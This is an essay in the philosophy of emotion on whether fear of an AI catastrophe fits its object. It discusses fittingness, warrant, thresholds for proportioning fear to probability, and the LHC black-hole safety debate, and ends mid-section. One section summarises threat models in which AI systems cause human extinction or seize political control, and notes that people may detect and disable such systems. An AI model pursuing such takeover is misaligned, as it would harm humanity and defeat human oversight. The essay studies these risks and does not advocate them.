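# When Fear of an Uncertain AI Catastrophe Is Fitting

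## What it means for fear to fit its object

In the philosophy of emotion, an emotion is fitting if it matches the thing it is about. Fear of a dog is fitting if the dog is dangerous, and grief is fitting if the mourner has lost someone or something of value. Philosophers usually compare fitting emotions to true beliefs. A fitting emotion matches its object in something like the way a true belief matches a fact, whether or not the emotion does any good. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person had to feel emotions that fit their objects, as Christine Tappolet recounts in *Foundations of Emotion* (2025).

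It is hard to judge whether fear of an AI catastrophe fits its object. People fear that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. This has not happened, nobody knows how probable it is, and informed people disagree about it, sometimes widely. Someone who lies awake over it may be seeing the situation accurately or may be frightened of very little, and there is no quick way to check. It is also easy to answer the wrong question, because people can mean several different things when they call a fear "reasonable" or "appropriate".

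### Four questions about one fear

In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, the philosopher James Fritz starts with envy. Suppose a woman hears that her rival has won a promotion, and she envies him. She then learns that the news was false, but some of her envy lingers. The lingering envy is inappropriate in a way that her initial envy was not. Neither usefulness nor virtue explains the difference, since her envy could have been just as useless and unvirtuous before she learned the truth.

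Strictly speaking, though, even the first pang matched only her evidence and not the world, because the rival never got the job. Philosophers therefore distinguish an emotion's fittingness from its *warrant*. An emotion is warranted when the person's evidence supports it, even if that evidence is misleading. (Fritz and some others call warrant "subjective fittingness".) Jonas Blatter's *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (2024) gives the example of someone who mistakenly believes, through no fault of their own, that they have won the lottery. Their joy is warranted, but it does not fit because there is no prize.

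Fear fits its object when the object is dangerous, and it is warranted when the evidence points to danger. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emotion, Andrea Scarantino and Ronald de Sousa imagine a shark swimming alongside you. Fear of it fits, because the shark is dangerous. If the shark is instead a realistic replica that harmless marine biologists are steering by remote control, your fear doesn't fit, but it is warranted because everything you can see points to a shark. Fear can also fit without being warranted, as when a swimmer has excellent reason to think a real shark is a replica but panics anyway.

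Philosophers call an emotion prudent if it makes the person's life go better, and even a fitting fear can be very imprudent. Scarantino and de Sousa describe someone in a burning house who panics, ignores the fireman's directions, and runs through the nearest door into the only part of the building with no exit. The panic is fitting because the fire is as dangerous as the person feels it to be. They also give an example of anger that is prudent but not fitting, in which a customer who has lost the receipt for some used merchandise shouts at a blameless clerk until the clerk gives in.

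Whether fear fits its object is a separate question from whether it is morally good to be afraid. A father swimming near a shark with his small daughter might owe it to her to stay calm, even though the shark is dangerous.

The same fear of AI can be fitting but poorly warranted, and can harm the person who feels it while reflecting well on his character. For example, a man might be terrified because he believed a news story about a laboratory accident, despite having good reason to think it was forged. If AI is on course for catastrophe, his fear may fit, though its warrant is poor. It may be wrecking his work and his marriage, and it may also do him credit if most of it is concern for other people's children.

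A fear can be consistent with a person's beliefs without being warranted. If someone believes that flying is dangerous and is afraid to fly, the fear coheres with the belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, but it does not fit, because accidents are so rare. Similarly, someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone and is frightened by the prospect is consistent, but that doesn't show that the certainty is based on evidence.

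### The moralistic fallacy

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000) that moral philosophers often confuse whether an emotion fits its object with whether it is right or good to feel it. The fallacy is to conclude that an emotion does not fit because it would be wrong to feel it, or that it does fit because it would be good to feel it. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms gave these examples. Suppose a wit makes a cutting joke at your friend's expense. You may be right that a good friend would be angry and not amused, but you commit the fallacy if you conclude that the joke was not funny. Or imagine treating a young soldier whose wound has disfigured him. He would be better off if you felt no disgust, but the wound is disgusting all the same.

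Envy is the emotion people most naturally misjudge, because they find it ugly and infer that the envious person has made some sort of mistake. D'Arms says that to show a mistake, they would have to show that the person is no worse off when a rival gets the award, and the ugliness of envy has no bearing on that.

The fact that an emotion is harmful, like the fact that it is wrong to feel, doesn't show that it is unfitting. Fritz imagines an eccentric billionaire who will pay you a thousand dollars if you feel no amusement at a very funny joke. The money is an excellent reason to want not to be amused, but it is no evidence that the joke is weak. Philosophers call such a consideration a *reason of the wrong kind* because it makes an emotion worth having or avoiding without bearing on whether the emotion fits. Some philosophers deny that it is a reason for or against the emotion at all, and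 would say that the money is only a reason to try not to be amused. Both sides agree that the offer doesn't make the joke less funny.

Both sides of the debate about AI often give reasons of the wrong kind. A critic might say that people should stop fearing an AI catastrophe because the fear makes students despair, or because it draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. If those claims are true, they may be strong reasons to want less fear, but they don't change how likely the catastrophe is or how bad it would be. An activist who says that people should be more afraid, because frightened voters would make governments act, is also giving a reason of the wrong kind. Either of them might be right about what people should feel, all things considered, without having addressed whether the fear is fitting.

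The distinction has become standard, but not everyone accepts all the conclusions D'Arms and Jacobson drew from it. Yao (2023) argues in *The Good Fit* that some ways of morally assessing an emotion are not open to their objection. The arguments about AI in the last paragraph are unlikely to be exceptions, because they are based only on the effects of being afraid.

D'Arms and Jacobson also distinguished two ways an emotion can fail to fit its object, which they called *shape* and *size*. An emotion has the wrong shape when it is the wrong kind of response. If the rival's new job is no better than yours, even a little envy is unfitting, because there is nothing to envy. An emotion has the wrong size when it is the right kind of response but too strong or too weak. If the rival's office is slightly nicer, a twinge of envy would fit, but a year of bitterness would be too strong. If a swimmer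 feels only faint unease beside a large shark, the fear is much too weak.

People who disagree about fear of AI may be disagreeing about its shape or about its size. One person may think AI poses no danger, so that any fear of it has the wrong shape. Another may accept the danger and object only to a dread that crowds out everything else in a life. A good argument that the risk is real, for example, could answer the objection about shape without answering the one about size.

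### Danger and uncertainty

Philosophers distinguish the particular thing a person fears, such as a dog, from the *formal object* of fear, which is the property the frightened person sees the dog as having. On the usual account, which Charlie Kurth (2015) gives in *Moral Anxiety and Moral Agency*, the formal object of fear is something like danger, and the formal object of anger is roughly an offense against you or your interests. To fear the dog is to see it as dangerous, so the fear fits if the dog is dangerous. The account also helps explain why frightened people fight, flee or freeze, since these are responses to danger.

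Blatter defines danger as a probability, greater than zero and smaller than one, of harm or damage to something valued. If harm is practically impossible, one can feel reassured. If it has certainly happened already, it is a loss, and sadness fits better than fear. If it is certain to happen, Blatter suggests that dread or despair may fit better, though this is more controversial. AI catastrophe falls between these extremes, since no one has shown it to be either impossible or inevitable.

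Some definitions of fear are stricter. The psychologist Richard Lazarus held that a person who is afraid must first have appraised something as an immediate, concrete and overwhelming physical danger. By that definition, most people could hardly fear an AI catastrophe at all, let alone fittingly, because to them it is neither immediate nor concrete. D'Arms thinks the definition is too narrow. People are afraid that a spouse will discover an affair, that a criminal has got into their bank account, or that they will go to Hell, and some of what they fear is unlikely or a long way off. This seems right, so a fear of AI is not disqualified just because the danger is distant or vague.

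In *Fear beyond danger*, Frédérique de Vignemont (2024) proposes a different formal object for fear, the unsafe. She starts from the claims that people are less afraid of a situation the better they feel they can handle it, and that some people face real danger without fear. On her view, whether a snake is unsafe depends on how dangerous it is and whether anyone has it under control. Whether fear of AI is fitting would likewise depend on both how much damage the technology could do and how well people can manage it.

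Anxiety has its own formal object, which Kurth calls *problematic uncertainty*. He describes anxiety as an aversive response to uncertainty about a possible threat, and says it also pushes people to deal with that uncertainty. To be anxious about a situation is to see in it a threat that is unpredictable, uncontrollable or otherwise open to question. In his example, you are talking with a new acquaintance, Sam, at a dinner party when the conversation turns awkward and Sam starts making less eye contact. You go back over what you said, become more careful, and apologize more readily when you interrupt. Kurth thinks anxiety is normally like this, moderate and rather useful, and that the paralyzing kind is the exception.

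Someone who takes an AI catastrophe seriously and has no idea how likely it is resembles the dinner guest at least as much as the swimmer. Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish fear from anxiety, so "fear" will refer to both here except where the difference matters. It matters, for example, to what Fritz calls the Simple View, on which anxiety fits any bad outcome that one's evidence leaves unsettled. It also matters to a condition that Kurth added in later work, that the anxious person must also have reason to look into the threat and reduce their exposure to it.

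### Whether "fearsome" can do without fear

It is true that fear fits what is fearsome, but not very informative if "fearsome" only means "such that fear of it would be fitting". The definition is then circular, and nobody could use it to find out whether a given fear fits. Blatter avoids this by appealing to danger instead, assuming that one can define danger without mentioning fear.

Tappolet, the best-known philosopher to accept the circle, argues in *Valeurs et émotions, les perspectives du néo-sentimentalisme* that it is not vicious and that the definition can still be informative. Kurth, Crosby and Basse (2018) explain the fuller version of her view in *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?*. She separates the concept from the property. Nobody could think of something as shameful without having felt shame, but things can be shameful regardless of anyone's ability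 to feel it. Applied to fear, this would mean that a creature without fear could not have the concept of the fearsome, but the cliff it was standing on would still be fearsome. Tappolet relies on practices that people already share to tell accurate emotions from inaccurate ones. For example, we discount the shame of someone whose medication clouds their judgment. The emotions to trust are those that such practices do not lead us to discount.

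D'Arms doubts that "dangerous" is independent of fear. He points out that you can choke on a cherry and that a madman can attack you in the street. If that made cherries and streets dangerous, everything would be dangerous and the word would be useless. So a danger must be a harm that is *sufficiently* likely and *sufficiently* bad. To explain what counts as sufficient, D'Arms imagines a rational alien with no emotions. It would understand harms and probabilities and adjust its conduct smoothly as they rose and fell, but it would find the point at which we start calling things dangerous arbitrary. Drawing a line there makes sense only for creatures who get frightened and wonder when they should be. For D'Arms, calling something dangerous is therefore a way of saying that it merits fear.

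The cherry is a problem for Blatter's definition as it stands, because the chance of choking on one is greater than zero. A higher threshold could fix this, but one would then have to say where the threshold goes and why, which is what D'Arms was asking.

This dispute bears on AI. D'Arms points out that people can agree about how likely concussion is when children head a soccer ball, and about how much damage it does, and still disagree about whether heading is dangerous. Two people might likewise agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is two percent, and agree about what would be lost, yet only one of them might find this frightening. If danger is just probability and harm, one of them has overlooked something. If D'Arms is right, they may have overlooked nothing, and more forecasting will not settle the matter, because they disagree about how much risk merits fear. He thinks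 this is a real question that people can discuss with reasons, but that a survey or a measurement will not decide it.

### What an AI catastrophe would be

In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes that people have in mind when they talk about existential risk from AI. In extinction, no human beings are left. In near-extinction, the human population falls drastically over thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In a loss of control, AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. *AI Survival Stories* does not count a loss of control alone as an existential risk. The phrase "AI catastrophe" is somewhat broader because it includes a permanent loss of control.

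"AI Survival Stories" reduces the case for expecting AI to destroy humanity to two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to think that one of the premises is false, and the paper sorts the ways this could happen into four "survival stories". Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, extremely powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that aim to do so. Fear of AI catastrophe can be fitting even if the argument is unsound, because fitting fear requires a danger, and there can be a danger even if one of the survival stories turns out to be true.

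How much danger AI poses, and what sort of fear that danger would merit, depend on several factors, which simpler cases let us consider one at a time. A lottery in which a single slip of paper brings ruin isolates probability, so we can ask whether fear becomes less fitting as the chance shrinks. The worry that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole isolates the stakes, because the chance was tiny but everything would have been lost. In laboratory experiments, psychologists vary the probability of an electric shock while volunteers wait for it. The volunteers' reactions show how people feel about a risk, which may differ from how it would be fitting to feel. A phone call that cuts out just after the words "the stock market has crashed" raises a puzzle, due to Blatter, about kinds of uncertainty and about warrant itself, because the listener's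 money is already either lost or safe.

Other cases are closer to AI. One researcher on AI risk believed in the danger for some time without fearing it, which raises the question of whether a lack of fear can be unfitting. Nuclear war has threatened people for decades, so it is the natural test of how long a fear can remain fitting. The warnings about AI in September 2026 raise the problem of expert disagreement. The *Terminator* films raise the question of whether coming from a film counts against a fear. A family waiting for news of a relative's surgery can do nothing to change the result, so their case tests whether fear can be fitting when it is not useful.

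## A lottery for a bad outcome and whether fear should follow probability

Fritz tests how much probability matters to fear with a case called Terrible Lottery, which holds the harm fixed and changes only the odds. Someone has entered you in a game of chance against your will. Your name is on one of 1,000 slips of paper, the rest are blank, and the organizers will soon draw one at random. If they draw your name, you will have to give away all your most prized possessions and live in solitary confinement for three months. If they draw a blank, nothing happens to anyone. Fritz thinks that if anxiety is ever fitting, it is fitting here, even though your chance of losing is only 1 in 1,000. He thinks some anxiety would still be fitting if there were 99,999 blank slips and your chance were 1 in 100,000, and anyone who doubts this can imagine a worse penalty.

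The lottery case supports the Simple View. According to Fritz, this view holds that anxiety about an outcome is fitting, meaning warranted, if and only if the outcome is bad and unsettled. Probability matters only to whether the outcome is unsettled, so the view implies that some anxiety about the lottery is fitting but doesn't specify how much.

"Unsettled" can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, an outcome is unsettled whenever its probability is above 0 and below 1. On the narrow reading, it is unsettled only when a reasonable person would suspend judgment about it. Many philosophers think lottery outcomes are unsettled in this narrow sense. They think you shouldn't believe outright that your name will stay in the hat, however many blank slips there are, perhaps because your only evidence is a statistic. But you can reasonably believe that Bigfoot will not murder you tonight.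 So on the narrow reading, anxiety is fitting about the lottery but not about Bigfoot, even if the two bad outcomes are equally probable.

A critic who puts AI catastrophe in the same class as Bigfoot can therefore accept the Simple View and still deny that anxiety about AI is fitting. But the critic then has to defend outright disbelief in AI catastrophe. Pointing out that the probability is low isn't enough, because it is low in the lottery too.

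### Whether fitting fear is demanded or only permitted

Fritz concludes from the Simple View that almost everyone feels less anxiety than the standard of fit demands. His first premise is that anxiety is fitting toward an enormous number of possible outcomes, such as getting cancer, one's country going to war in the next year, or losing a job in a recession, because they are all bad and unsettled. His second premise is that when an emotion is fitting, the standard of fit demands it and does not merely permit it. A customer who doesn't smoke on a patio where smoking is permitted breaks no rule, but a person whom tax law requires to file a return breaks the law by not filing. Fritz thinks people fall short of fit if they don't feel all this anxiety, but he does not think it would be good for them to feel it.

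The natural objection to the second premise is that no one has the capacity to be anxious, angry, delighted and amused about everything that merits it. Perhaps, then, fitting emotions are permitted rather than required. Fritz replies that fit must at least rule some emotions out, or else a person could fittingly be gleeful about a good friend's serious injury. His opponents can accept this and still hold that it is never a mistake to lack a fitting emotion.

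Fritz argues against them, starting with a case of anxiety that is too weak. Suppose he learns that there is a significant chance of massive ecological disaster, and he feels only the slight twinge he gets when his niece is running carelessly around a playground and may stub her toe. The twinge is the right kind of response, but it is far too small. Almost everyone accepts that anxiety can be too strong for its object, and Fritz asks why it could never be too weak. Extreme anxiety is unhealthy and slight anxiety isn't, but that difference doesn't affect whether anxiety fits its object.

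Fritz (2023) argues in *Unfitting Absent Emotion* that feeling no fear at all can also be unfitting. He imagines watching a news report that a hurricane is about to wipe out his hometown, probably killing many of his closest friends and family. If a tiny twinge of fear would be too weak, feeling nothing would hardly correct the mistake. He compares this to credence. If the evidence supports a credence of about 0.8 in some claim, then 0.5 is too low and 0.01 is much too low. It would be bizarre to count 0.01 as irrational and 0 as fine.

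This step is hard to resist, but it applies only where a twinge would be too weak, and some dangers may be so small that a twinge would be enough. In *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like* (2023), Fritz argues that a range of intensities can fit the same object, and that the range sometimes includes zero. Suppose a careless banking mistake costs you $5, and the smallest regret you can feel is a fitting response. If you had been half as careless and lost $2.50, Fritz thinks it could be fitting to feel that same tiny regret or none at all. The emotion is then fitting but not required. It is required only when the range excludes zero.

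Fritz argues that a response can leave something out without getting it wrong, so the tiny regret need not fit better than the shrug just because it registers a loss that the shrug leaves out. The bottom half of a photograph, for example, shows less than the whole but is no less accurate.

This helps with Terrible Lottery. When the chance of solitary confinement is 1 in 1,000, indifference seems too weak a response. At 1 in 100,000, this is less clear. One could agree with Fritz that a little anxiety would be fitting at those odds, but deny that a calm person has made any mistake.

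It is also unclear what our reactions to these cases show. A man who feels nothing as a hurricane approaches his family seems cold, but we may be judging his character rather than whether his emotions fit. Fritz admits that it can be hard to tell which standard an intuition reflects, but he points out that we also say "oh, come on; that joke's funny" to someone who isn't amused, which has nothing to do with morality. This reply seems fair, and it leaves room to admire fearless people. Paytas (2021), in *Be not afraid*, argues that people who put themselves in harm's way out of duty or love, without having to overcome fear, show an excellence that courage does not capture. They may be better people than the rest of us, but it doesn't follow that their calm fits the danger.

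### Two ways to limit the demand

Even with exceptions for trivial losses, the standard of fit still requires a lot of anxiety. It could be limited to things a person is paying attention to, so that someone who has never thought about AI catastrophe would not fall short by feeling nothing about it. Fritz finds this odd, because a self-centered person could escape any requirement to feel distress about racial injustice just by never thinking about it. The standard could also cover whatever people *ought* to attend to, but then it would require more anxiety again.

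Fritz is willing to grant the limit for the sake of argument, because he thinks it doesn't help much. Anger is fitting only once you learn that someone has done something wrong, but for anxiety to be fitting you only have to notice that something bad might happen, which you can do all day just by thinking. The limit would make a real difference to fear of AI, though. A woman who thinks about AI for ten minutes a month would fall short only if she felt too little fear during those ten minutes, and she wouldn't have to think about it more often.

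People who think about AI usually have other worries too, such as the rent or a sick parent, which may leave them little capacity to fear anything else. In *Unfitting Absent Emotion*, Fritz describes Reza, who hears a funny joke just after learning that a beloved relative has died and is barely amused. If grief made amusement unfitting, no joke Reza heard that day could be funnier than another, yet he might rightly judge that one was. A milder proposal is that strong feelings about one thing make a wider range of responses to other things fitting, including no response. Fritz thinks its defenders would need to explain why. They might appeal to the principle that fit never requires more than a person can feel, but he rejects it because, just before someone reacts to several grave matters at once, each may call for a strong response, even though no one could feel them all together. This removes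 one explanation for the milder proposal but doesn't show that the proposal is false. If Fritz is right, an exhausted parent who has no fear left for AI is blameless, but her lack of fear is still unfitting.

The second proposed limit is a threshold. Fit would require anxiety only about outcomes that are bad enough and probable enough, and the worse the outcome, the less probable it would have to be. Anxiety about lesser risks would be optional. Fritz thinks it would be hard to explain why the threshold lies where it does, but his main objection is that any believable threshold must be low.

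Fritz argues for this with a case he calls Dangerous Toy. He is watching a child play with a toy, and an unbreakable transparent barrier stops him from intervening. On his evidence, there is about a 5 percent chance that the toy will slip and permanently blind the child in one eye. Fritz thinks it would be unfitting to focus entirely on the danger and stay perfectly calm throughout. A threshold low enough to cover this case would also cover many outcomes in the evening news that are both worse and more probable.

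Fritz invites readers who find 5 percent too low to imagine a higher number. For those who think the injury isn't bad enough, he continues the story. The toy slips and blinds the child in one eye, causing enormous pain, and the onlooker still feels nothing. Most people would find this unfitting, so the injury must be bad enough to require some emotion. This is convincing about how bad the injury is, but it can't show that a 5 percent chance is high enough. Someone could accept that anxiety is required at 30 percent and deny that it is at 5 percent.

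Suppose, though, that Fritz is right about the toy. A mother who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within her daughter's lifetime must also think there is at least a 1 percent chance that it will kill her daughter. That is a fifth of the probability in Dangerous Toy, but death is far worse than losing the sight of one eye. On most ways of weighing badness against probability, the risk to her daughter alone is above the threshold. If fear should grow with the stakes, the deaths of billions of other people would put the risk further above it.

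### Three rules for the size of fear

Knowing that some fear is fitting doesn't tell us how much fear is fitting. Imagine three people who agree about what an AI catastrophe would destroy but disagree about its probability. Ana puts it at 1 percent, Ben at 10 percent and Carla at 50 percent, and each has evidence that supports the estimate. Must Carla be fifty times as afraid as Ana?

She must if the intensity of fear should be proportional to probability multiplied by harm. The idea that probability should govern fear is old. Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole's *Logic* (1662) describes judgments about future events as regulating our hopes and fears, and it criticizes people who consider how good or bad an outcome would be but ignore how likely it is. Lotteries attract players because twenty thousand crowns for one crown sounds like a bargain, and players don't consider that each of them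 may be thirty thousand times more likely to lose than to win.

Under the proportional rule, the fear that fits Terrible Lottery falls by a factor of 100 when the chance drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The rule is simple and treats fear like expected loss. But people can feel fear only within a limited range of intensity. If a 1 percent chance of catastrophe merits moderate worry, a 50 percent chance merits fifty times as much, and it is unclear what that would be. If a 50 percent chance merits the worst terror a person can feel, a 1 percent chance may merit something barely noticeable. Fritz would not treat the first problem as a refutation, because he thinks standards can exceed our abilities, as the standard of perfectly coherent credences does.

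A threshold rule, such as D'Arms's requirement that a danger be sufficiently likely and sufficiently bad, avoids these ratios. In a passage quoted in Sam Mason's *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, D'Arms and Jacobson explain "sufficiently" as enough to merit "complete and immediate attention" to avoiding the threat. If the threshold for an AI catastrophe is 5 percent, fear is fitting for Ben and Carla but not for Ana. If it is half a percent, fear is fitting for all three. Either way, the threshold determines whether fear has the right shape, but not what size it should be. A further rule that everyone above the threshold should be equally afraid would settle the size, but it would also mean that Carla should be no more afraid than Ben and that, with a 5 percent threshold, someone whose estimate rose from 4.9 to 5.1 percent should go from calm to full fear.

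A third possibility is that fear should rise with probability, but by less with each additional percentage point. For instance, fitting fear might be proportional to the square root of probability. Ben should then be about three times as afraid as Ana, and Carla about seven times. If Terrible Lottery were a hundred times less likely to ruin you, the fitting fear would be only ten times smaller, which is consistent with Fritz's view that some anxiety remains fitting. The rule also distinguishes between small risks without requiring impossible terror at large ones. But other curves also flatten as probability rises, and it isn't obvious why fitting fear should follow any of them. The rule may appeal to us only because it resembles how people actually feel about probabilities, which is a matter for experiments.

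Anxiety may need a different curve, because it responds to uncertainty. A common measure of uncertainty multiplies the probability that an outcome will happen by the probability that it won't. If fitting anxiety were proportional to that, Carla should be about twenty-five times as anxious as Ana. But someone who thought catastrophe 90 percent likely should be only as anxious as Ben, which is believable only if dread replaces anxiety as doubt disappears.

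With Ana's fear set at 1 wherever a rule gives ratios, the results are:

| Rule | Ana (1%) | Ben (10%) | Carla (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to probability | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Threshold at 5% | No fear | Fear | Fear |
| Square root of probability | 1 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Uncertainty (anxiety only) | 1 | 9.1 | 25.3 |

The rules also give different results when someone divides one danger into several. Suppose Ben thinks there are ten ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 1 percent chance, and that at most one of them will happen. On the proportional rule, the ten small fears add up to the fear that fits the whole 10 percent danger. On the square-root rule, they add up to about three times as much. With a 5 percent threshold, the catastrophe as a whole merits fear, but none of the ten ways does when considered separately. This counts in favor of the proportional rule, unless it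 is a mistake to add such fears together. It may be a mistake, since someone who worries that a burglar will come in by the door or the window has one fear of burglary and not the sum of two. But a defender of the threshold would still have to explain why Ben should consider the catastrophe as a whole rather than each way separately.

All of these rules make the size of a danger depend on its probability. *Three conceptions of risk* contrasts this standard account with two others. A modal account measures risk by how similar to the actual world the nearest possible world is in which the bad outcome happens. A normic account measures it by how normal such a world could be. Adding tickets to a fair lottery makes any one ticket less likely to be drawn, but its being drawn remains just as close and just as normal a possibility. If fear should follow closeness or normality, you should be as afraid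 of Terrible Lottery at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 1,000. That can't be all that determines how much to fear, but it may explain why such a tiny chance still seems like a real possibility. These accounts are harder to apply to AI, because a catastrophe would not be a random draw. Ana and Carla may disagree about how much would have to go differently for it to happen, as well as about its probability.

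It is also unclear which aspect of Carla's fear should be fifty times as great as Ana's. Mason holds that the strength of a fitting emotion must be proportional to the degree to which its object merits the emotion. This resembles the proportional rule, but Mason does not claim that danger is proportional to probability. Mason also thinks that an emotion's strength depends on several things, including how it represents its object, how firmly it holds attention, and how strongly it motivates. In one example, Tony's fear accurately represents something as mildly dangerous, but it is too strong because he can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away. These aspects of fear can't all grow at the same rate. Carla can easily regard the catastrophe as fifty times as likely as Ana does. But if it is fitting for Ana to be preoccupied with it for half an hour a day, fifty times as much preoccupation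 would take Carla twenty-five hours a day.

Nothing in this work shows that Carla must be fifty times as afraid as Ana. If the size of a danger depends on its probability, and the harm is the same, Carla's danger is greater than Ana's and merits more fear. Fritz and Mason agree that her fear could be too weak or too strong, but neither offers a formula for how strong it should be. Both also allow that more than one intensity may fit the same danger, so the ranges for Ben and Carla might overlap, and it could be fitting for them to be equally afraid. Fritz leaves open that two people with different emotional sensibilities could fittingly respond to the same situation in very different ways. It may therefore be easier to compare Carla's own fear at two different times. If new evidence lowered her estimate from 50 percent to 1 percent and her fear stayed the same, it would be hard to believe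 that her fear was fitting both times, even if nobody could say how much calmer she should have become.

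## Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider and whether fear should follow the stakes

Terrible Lottery tested how much the odds matter to fear. The fear that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth tests whether high enough stakes can make strong fear fitting, however small the odds.

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the physics laboratory CERN makes protons collide at almost the speed of light. Before the collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a small black hole, which would sink into the Earth and swallow it. People had feared the same of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island in 1999. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied to a worried letter in a science magazine that black holes at RHIC were not credible. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy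 our planet?*, suspected that a comment of Wilczek's in *Scientific American* had set off a different scare, about "strangelets". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that, if stable and negatively charged, might convert the atoms around it into more of the same until the planet was gone. Wilczek's comment compared strangelets to a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches.

### Why physicists thought the collider was safe

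CERN asked five physicists to review the danger. Their report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), argued mainly that similar collisions had already happened in nature without harm. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, and some of these collisions release more energy than the LHC's. By their estimate, the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programs, and the Sun about a billion.

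This comparison is imperfect because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the collider might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues had several replies. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, although nobody has observed it directly. If a black hole lasted, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped charged black holes long ago, with no visible harm. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even uncharged black holes, so any that grew quickly would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If they grew slowly, the Earth would have billions of years left. The review concluded that there was no basis for "any conceivable threat".

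### The earlier bounds and what they left out

The physicists who defended RHIC had been more willing to give numbers. Dar and colleagues dealt with the problem of speed by considering head-on collisions between two cosmic rays in space, which could leave a strangelet moving slowly. Over billions of years, slow strangelets would drift into the gas that forms new stars, and a star that contained one would eventually explode. Astronomers see only a few stars explode per galaxy every thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. Dar and colleagues calculated that RHIC's chance of making one was below about 2 in a billion per year, and concluded that the machine could run safely for 500 million years.

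The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, running RHIC for 500 million years would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. For the ten years RHIC was meant to run, the bound came to 2 in 100 million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists who had calculated the bound, called the multiplication "absurd".

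Jaffe, Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon in a similar way in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Kent reports that in their first version they described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after he criticized it. In the revised version, they rely mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets cannot form, and take no position on how much risk would be acceptable.

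Kent also stressed that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The survival of the Moon shows that the risk is below a certain level, but not how far below. If current theory is right, Kent says, the risk is exactly zero. So someone who feared RHIC because it "would kill 120 people on average" was mistaking an upper bound for an estimate. But it was also a mistake to find the bound reassuring just because 2 in 100 million sounds small.

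### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A calculation can also give a tiny probability because it contains an error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what you should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They answer that the report gives only the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Where X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability you need is:

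P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Replacing that figure with a far smaller one would barely change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the 2008 review, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

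Ord and colleagues give evidence that good arguments often fail. Dar and colleagues reach their bound in about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in the argument. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

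In the collider debate, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to observe its destruction. They instead based a bound on how late the Earth formed, reasoning that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilizations would have arisen earlier than ours. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* identified a "fundamental error" in this argument. If catastrophes destroy existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence of how frequent catastrophes are. The survival of the white dwarfs in the 2008 review is better evidence, because we would still be here if black holes had destroyed them.

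The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that the LHC would be worth running if it caused no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. But their evidence is about how often experts make mistakes, not how often a mistake conceals a real danger. Even if the 2008 review contained an arithmetical error, tiny black holes would probably still evaporate. As Ord and colleagues acknowledge, the review also had several layers, so if one failed, the next still offered some protection. The true figure could therefore be far below 0.15 percent, though they are right that this needs an argument.

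### Eighty expected deaths

Suppose the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would have meant a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. The overall chance is then 1 in 100 million, or 80 expected deaths with today's population of about eight billion. Should someone who accepted these figures have been as afraid of the collider as of an accident certain to kill 80 people?

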